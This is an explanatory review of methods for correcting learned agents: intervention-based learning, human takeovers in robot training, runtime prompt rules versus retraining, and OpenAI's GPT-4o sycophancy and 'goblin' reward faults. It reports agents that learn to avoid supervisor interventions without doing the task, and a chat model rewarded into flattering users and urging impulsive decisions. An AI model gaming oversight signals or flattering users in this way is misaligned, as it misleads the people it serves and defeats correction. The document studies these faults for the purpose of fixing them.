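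*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) considers an agent whose only goal is to avoid interventions. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so the supervisor never had to intervene, but the lander never landed. Similarly, the operator never has to intervene when the box robot stays indoors.

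Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor steps in when the agent takes action a in state s, and let d(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends taking that action in that state, with later steps counting less. The intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions. Only the best policy has a rate of zero if the supervisor steps in at every action that differs from the best one. But if the supervisor objects to just one action in one state, every policy that avoids that action there has a rate of zero, so the rate does not distinguish the good policies among them from the bad ones.

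Pronovost and colleagues therefore add a second term, which penalises the agent for departing from its original policy, π₀, in a method called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). When the weight on this term is very small, RIFT chooses among the policies that avoid all interventions, if any exist, and rewards each action with log π₀(a | s). If the original lander descends gently with probability 0.6 and hovers with probability 0.1, descending earns −0.51 and hovering earns −2.30, so RIFT favours landing. RLIF in effect gives both actions a reward of zero.

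In experiments, RIFT improved policies under a wide range of supervisors, while RLIF did well only when the interventions were highly informative. RIFT also provably never raises the intervention rate above the original policy's. But this doesn't guarantee success at the task. If the original policy has a fault that the supervisor doesn't notice, staying close to that policy will tend to preserve the fault.

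### When people take over

Operators may still prefer to train the agent on takeovers, because takeovers are relatively easy to provide. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), people had a lower workload when they corrected trained drones in a simulated airport defence than when they controlled untrained ones. Both the drones' training and the person's task differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervising by takeover.

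Programs that stand in for human supervisors in experiments often step in when an action is clearly worse than the best one available. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether real people do the same. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to judge how good each state and action was.

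The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as close to the best available as at other times, but it had made less recent progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this progress as V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), where V is the reference value of a state and k is a number of steps. People tended to take over after V had levelled off or fallen for a while, so they were reacting to a lack of progress rather than to a single bad action.

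The researchers built a simulated supervisor on this principle, which takes over with one probability when progress is below a threshold and another when it isn't. Tests with the simulated supervisor ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But the researchers had tuned the supervisor's settings on human data, and eight people in a pilot study can't represent everyone who might supervise a robot.

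If the finding holds more widely, the cause of a takeover can't be reliably inferred from when it happens. Suppose an arm grips a cup badly at step 20 and then pushes it against a shelf until someone takes over at step 60. A rule based on the state at step 60 would apply too late to prevent the bad grip. A takeover penalty would also be a weak correction for the grip. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 10 at step 60 counts for only about 1.3 at step 20, and the agent has to learn which of the 40 steps before the takeover caused it.

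People may also overlook a harmful action that doesn't slow the robot down, and may step in when the robot is right to wait. For example, a parcel robot makes no progress while it puts down its load to let somebody pass. If an impatient supervisor takes over each time, a rule or penalty learned from those takeovers could teach the robot to push past people.

The corrections also need checking, because by the reference values they were worse than both the reference policy's actions and people's own full demonstrations. People also sometimes solved the task differently from the robot, for example by grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp from the right. Either way can work, but a runtime rule that copies the human's move could pull the arm away from a grasp that was about to succeed.

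Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as hints about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the steps where a person is in control, and uses a second value function to keep that bonus from spreading to earlier steps. If it did spread, the robot could learn to repeat the mistakes that make people take over. They report 10 to 50 percent higher success than competing methods.

To write a rule for a frozen policy, engineers can instead keep the recording from before each takeover, find where progress stopped, and replay the run in a simulator from several earlier points, trying a different action at each. The latest point where a different action prevents the stall is a better candidate for the rule's condition than the takeover. This method requires a measure of progress, and if that measure comes from a faulty reward, the robot may seem to be making good progress until someone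 stops it.

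## Choosing and combining the two in deployed systems

Operators often have to correct a fault in a deployed agent before anyone knows its cause, so the first correction tends to be temporary. OpenAI has published accounts of two such faults in the language models behind ChatGPT. Both came at least partly from rewards, and in both cases the company's response included giving a model written instructions at runtime.

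### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a request, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of these models, GPT-4o, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

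According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If either new signal is added alone and makes up 20 percent of the total reward, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, so a team that tested the signals one at a time would approve both. If both are added at 20 percent each, the primary signal's share drops to 60 percent and the flattering answer scores higher,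 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's automated evaluations and a small user trial both looked good before the release. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was now part of the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

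OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, a text that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. It gives no measurements of how well this worked, but it evidently didn't think the new prompt was enough. Retraining the model would have taken longer than a rollback, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

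In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. It also committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI did not report in either statement whether a model trained with the planned changes flattered people less.

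### Goblins from a personality reward

The second fault was much less serious, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company found that most of the goblin mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

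That pattern didn't establish the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt itself asked for playful language. OpenAI then ran a check much like the score test, comparing the reward signals' scores for answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The signal for the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets, so this was a reward fault.

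The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suspects the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. The Diplomacy agent's duplicate diary entries were a similar case of a rewarded habit appearing where it was not rewarded.

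OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. The filtering mattered because the old examples could have taught a new model to overuse those words even without the reward. It required care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against this to the prompt in Codex, its coding agent. The new training set-up may have solved the problem, but OpenAI gives no figures for a later model trained with it, so this is unconfirmed.

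### Why a prompt is weaker than a shield

A shield checks the agent's output and blocks every forbidden action, as long as the check works. A prompt adds text p to the input, so the model still chooses the action, but from π(a | s, p) instead of π(a | s). The instruction works only to the extent that training has made the model follow instructions, and other text in the conversation may weaken its effect.

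Even rare failures happen often in a widely used system. OpenAI said in its first statement on sycophancy that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week and an instruction failed in one conversation out of 10,000, it would fail 50,000 times a week.

Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the Codex instruction banned mentions of goblins and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and that it appeared twice in the prompt. The repetition may have been meant to make the model more likely to comply. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who like goblins. An operator couldn't rely on a safety rule that users could remove so easily.

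A filter on the word "goblin" would be far more reliable than the prompt, but it would ruin a fairy tale or the code for a fantasy game. The prompt can allow relevant uses because the model interprets the instruction. No list of forbidden words would work for sycophancy, so a shield would need a second model to judge each answer, and that model would also make mistakes.

### What the operator has to weigh

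The table compares the two methods on six practical points.

| | New reward and retraining | Runtime guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | An hour to several months | Almost at once, if someone has a good rule |
| Next correction | Another training run, which can include several corrections | Another rule, which may conflict with earlier ones |
| Reversal | Restore the old weights and lose other improvements | Delete the rule |
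| Situations nobody listed | The new behaviour may extend to them, for better or worse | A fixed rule doesn't cover them |
| Continuing human work | Ordinary monitoring | Maintaining rules and sensors, or supervising the agent |
| What to test again | Everything the old policy did well | The states where the rule acts and those it leads to |

Training times vary widely. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a robot learned most of its tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours each. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites more than a month of training for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Collecting data can take longer than training, as it did for EXPLORA's network agents. A company that trains one large model after another may also have to wait for the next one, as in the goblin case.

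OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then trains a single model with all of them. This saves time, but GPT-4o illustrates the risk that changes that work well separately can cause problems when combined. Lists of rules can have the same problem. None of the studies discussed here follows an operator through dozens of corrections, so there is no good evidence on when a growing list of rules becomes more work than retraining.

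Undoing a change can be harder than restoring a file. When OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, it also lost any improvements the update had made. The goblin reward left traces in the training data after the personality was gone. A deleted rule leaves no trace in a frozen policy, but engineers who train a successor on records of the guided agent may pass on the rule's effects through that data.

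Retraining plausibly covers unlisted situations better than runtime guidance, because a new reward removes the incentive for the old behaviour. But wider coverage isn't always welcome, as when the goblins spread to conversations outside the reward's intended scope. No study discussed here compares a guided agent with one retrained on a new reward in the same unlisted situations. The claim that a rule needs less testing is also based on how rules work, not on a measured comparison.

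A narrow rule is a sensible first response to an urgent fault if a program can recognise the situations where the fault occurs. If the fault arrived with a recent update and the previous version was acceptable, a rollback may be better than either method. A rollback wouldn't have helped much with the goblins, since earlier versions had them too. After retraining, at least one test should use a measure that is not part of the reward. Repeating OpenAI's user trials would not have provided such a measure.

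### A guide while retraining proceeds

The simplest way to combine the two is to keep a runtime rule in place until a retrained policy is ready. The rule only hides the fault, because the old weights still produce it. To check whether retraining has removed the fault, engineers have to test the new policy with the rule switched off, preferably in a simulator. They can also run the rule without letting it act and count how often it would have intervened. If the rule used to intervene 40 times a day and would still have intervened 38 times, the retraining has done little.

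Engineers can also train the new policy with the rule in place. The policy can then account for the rule in its planning, as Kalweit and colleagues' agent did, but it may also come to depend on the rule, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' agents did on their safety filter. This approach makes sense if the rule will stay permanently. If the rule will be removed, engineers can tell whether the policy has learned the correction only by testing it without the rule.

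### Turning takeovers into training data

When a person takes over from a robot, they stop a mistake and also show the robot what to do. Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, uses these takeovers to teach robot arms tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot gets a reward only for completing the task, with a small penalty for gripper actions in some tasks.

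The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The program keeps one store of demonstrations and one of practice. It puts the robot's own steps in the practice store and the person's corrections in both. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store. If the demonstration store holds 2,500 steps, 500 of them corrections, and the practice store holds 20,000 in all, the program will pick any given correction nine times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

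After training, the robots succeeded in every test on every task, and most tasks were tested 100 times. Policies that learned only by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7 percent, although for most tasks they had a similar number of practice runs and corrections. In the tasks whose training curves Luo and colleagues show, the share of steps under human control fell to zero, which is good evidence that the policy had learned the corrected behavior.

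The takeovers mattered for the harder tasks. Without them, even 200 demonstrations produced a success rate of only 48 percent for the memory card and zero for a car dashboard. Flipping an object in a pan still worked every time, but it is hard for a person to step in during that task. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the program then overestimates the value of what the robot was doing, which can make training unstable.

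They trained new policies rather than repairing deployed ones. The method also leaves the reward unchanged, so it can't correct a fault in the reward. Suppose a supervisor repeatedly takes over from the parcel robot and delivers the parcel. From those runs, the program learns that delivery is worth 4.645, but it still estimates the loop's value at 5.263, so it trains the robot to keep looping.

Imitation avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reward. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that learns by imitation while the robot is in service. The robot works under supervision, a new policy trains on records of that work, and the robot uses the new policy in the next round.

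Sirius raises the share of takeovers in the training data to 50 percent, leaves out the 15 steps before each takeover, and keeps the share of demonstrations unchanged. The robot's other steps make up the rest. If the original records contain 5 percent takeovers, 5 percent steps just before them, 15 percent demonstrations and 75 percent other robot steps, each takeover step gets a weight of 10 and each of the other robot steps gets a weight of 0.47.

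Those 15 steps correspond to the operator's average reaction time of about two seconds. But if people take over only after progress has stalled for a while, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, the mistake may have happened much earlier. Sirius would then copy the mistake as normal behaviour.

After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate in all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on real robots, and that people had to take over less in later rounds. The evidence is limited, since each task had only one human operator and the real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 attempts. Because the person and the robot together completed the task every time, Liu and colleagues also tested the policy alone to see whether it was improving.

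They also tested discarding some runs, since the records keep growing. In one simulated task, the system had collected over 3,000 runs by the third round. Keeping only 500, by discarding those with the fewest takeovers first, gave results at least as good as keeping them all and made training twice as fast. But a person still had to watch the robot constantly.

### Automating the takeovers

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, hand most of the takeovers to a program. It estimates how close the robot is to success, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk from its recent progress:

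R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ_rⁱ [ε − (V_{t−i} − V_{t−i−1})].

Here ε is the progress expected at each step, γ_r makes older steps count less, and the sum covers the last K steps. If V rises by exactly ε at every step, the risk is zero. If V instead stays at 0.3 for five steps, with ε = 0.02 and γ_r = 0.9, the sum is 0.082 and the risk is 0.057. The same stall at V = 0.9 gives a risk of only 0.008, because the robot is nearly finished.

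When the risk is high enough, the program searches past takeovers for a similar situation and moves the arm towards a promising state that followed it. This can save the human supervisor some work, but V, like any measure of progress, can mislead if it comes from a faulty reward.

A newer version, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training when to help. A scheduler chooses among the robot's policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a program written for the task. The scheduler loses some reward each time it uses either of the two helpers. It might still keep choosing a reliable helper, in which case the policy would get little practice and nobody could tell how good the policy had become.

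The system therefore reserves periods in which the policy must act alone. The policy passes if it completes the task or moves far enough along the demonstrated path without straying. The periods get longer after several passes and shorter after a safety failure or a large deviation. Operators could use the same test with other guides to check whether the policy has learned a correction.

The table shows average results from the two papers, which used slightly different sets of five tasks.

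| Method | Success, Deng and colleagues | Steps under human control | Success, Lin and colleagues | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The reduction in human work is large in both papers, but the gain in success is less certain. Deng and colleagues tested each method 20 times per task, so the difference between 81 and 88 percent could easily be due to chance, and there was no difference in the second paper. HIL-SERL also did much worse in both papers than in the tests by Luo and colleagues, which suggests that results depend heavily on the tasks and the training set-up.

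The second paper may also mix results from two sets of experiments. Both papers report the same rates of human control for UniIntervene, 15.8 percent for inserting a tube and 10.9 percent for wiping a whiteboard. But HIL-SERL's rates are higher in the second paper, up from 30.2 to 39.65 percent for the tube and from 30.5 to 63.11 percent for the whiteboard. If Lin and colleagues reran only HIL-SERL, the two methods may not have been tested under the same conditions.

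A low rate of human control also doesn't prove that the policy can work alone, because the rate doesn't count automated help. In Deng and colleagues' formulation, the recovery program can also override the policy at deployment. If the program was active in the final tests, the 88 percent measures the policy and the program together.

### Retraining from decisive moments

Engineers can also use an explanation to decide where an agent should practise. Cheng et al. (2023), in *StateMask*, propose patching a policy's errors by resetting a simulator to one of the critical steps their method finds and continuing training from there. Each episode then includes a situation the agent might otherwise have reached only occasionally.

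But if every episode starts at a critical step, the agent can overfit to those situations. Further training may also fail to correct a behavior if every small change to it makes the agent perform worse. RICE, by some of the same researchers, tries to solve both problems.

With probability p, RICE runs the original agent, finds the most critical step of that run and starts the next training episode there. Otherwise, the episode starts in the normal way, so the agent keeps practising the whole task. RICE also adds an exploration bonus, which gives this reward at each step:

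R + λ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖².

The network f has fixed random weights, and a second network, f̂, learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor in unfamiliar states, so the agent earns a bonus reward for visiting them. As these states become familiar, the error and the bonus shrink, leaving the task's own reward.

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robot tasks and four applications, including driving and defending a computer network. They report that RICE improved agents more than StateMask's original retraining method did, and more than retraining from randomly chosen starting states. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that the explanation helped beyond adding variety to the starting points.

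RICE's method for finding critical steps assumes that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, which can be false where the agent has a fault. For example, if a Pac-Man agent always walks into one particular wall, a random move there would usually be better. RICE could then replace the agent's action without lowering the score, so it would mark the step as unimportant. RICE's theoretical guarantee also requires the original agent to visit every state that the best policy would visit. Jueng's agent, which went straight to the pit, would not meet this condition, although the exploration bonus might still help it find the goal.

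When RICE works, the correction becomes part of the policy, so no runtime guide is needed afterwards. But RICE still measures success by the old reward, so it can fix faults in learning but not faults in the reward. Engineers could first correct the reward, then start some training episodes at points where the old and new rewards favour different actions. This would give the parcel robot more practice at giving way to people, provided the new reward took them into account.
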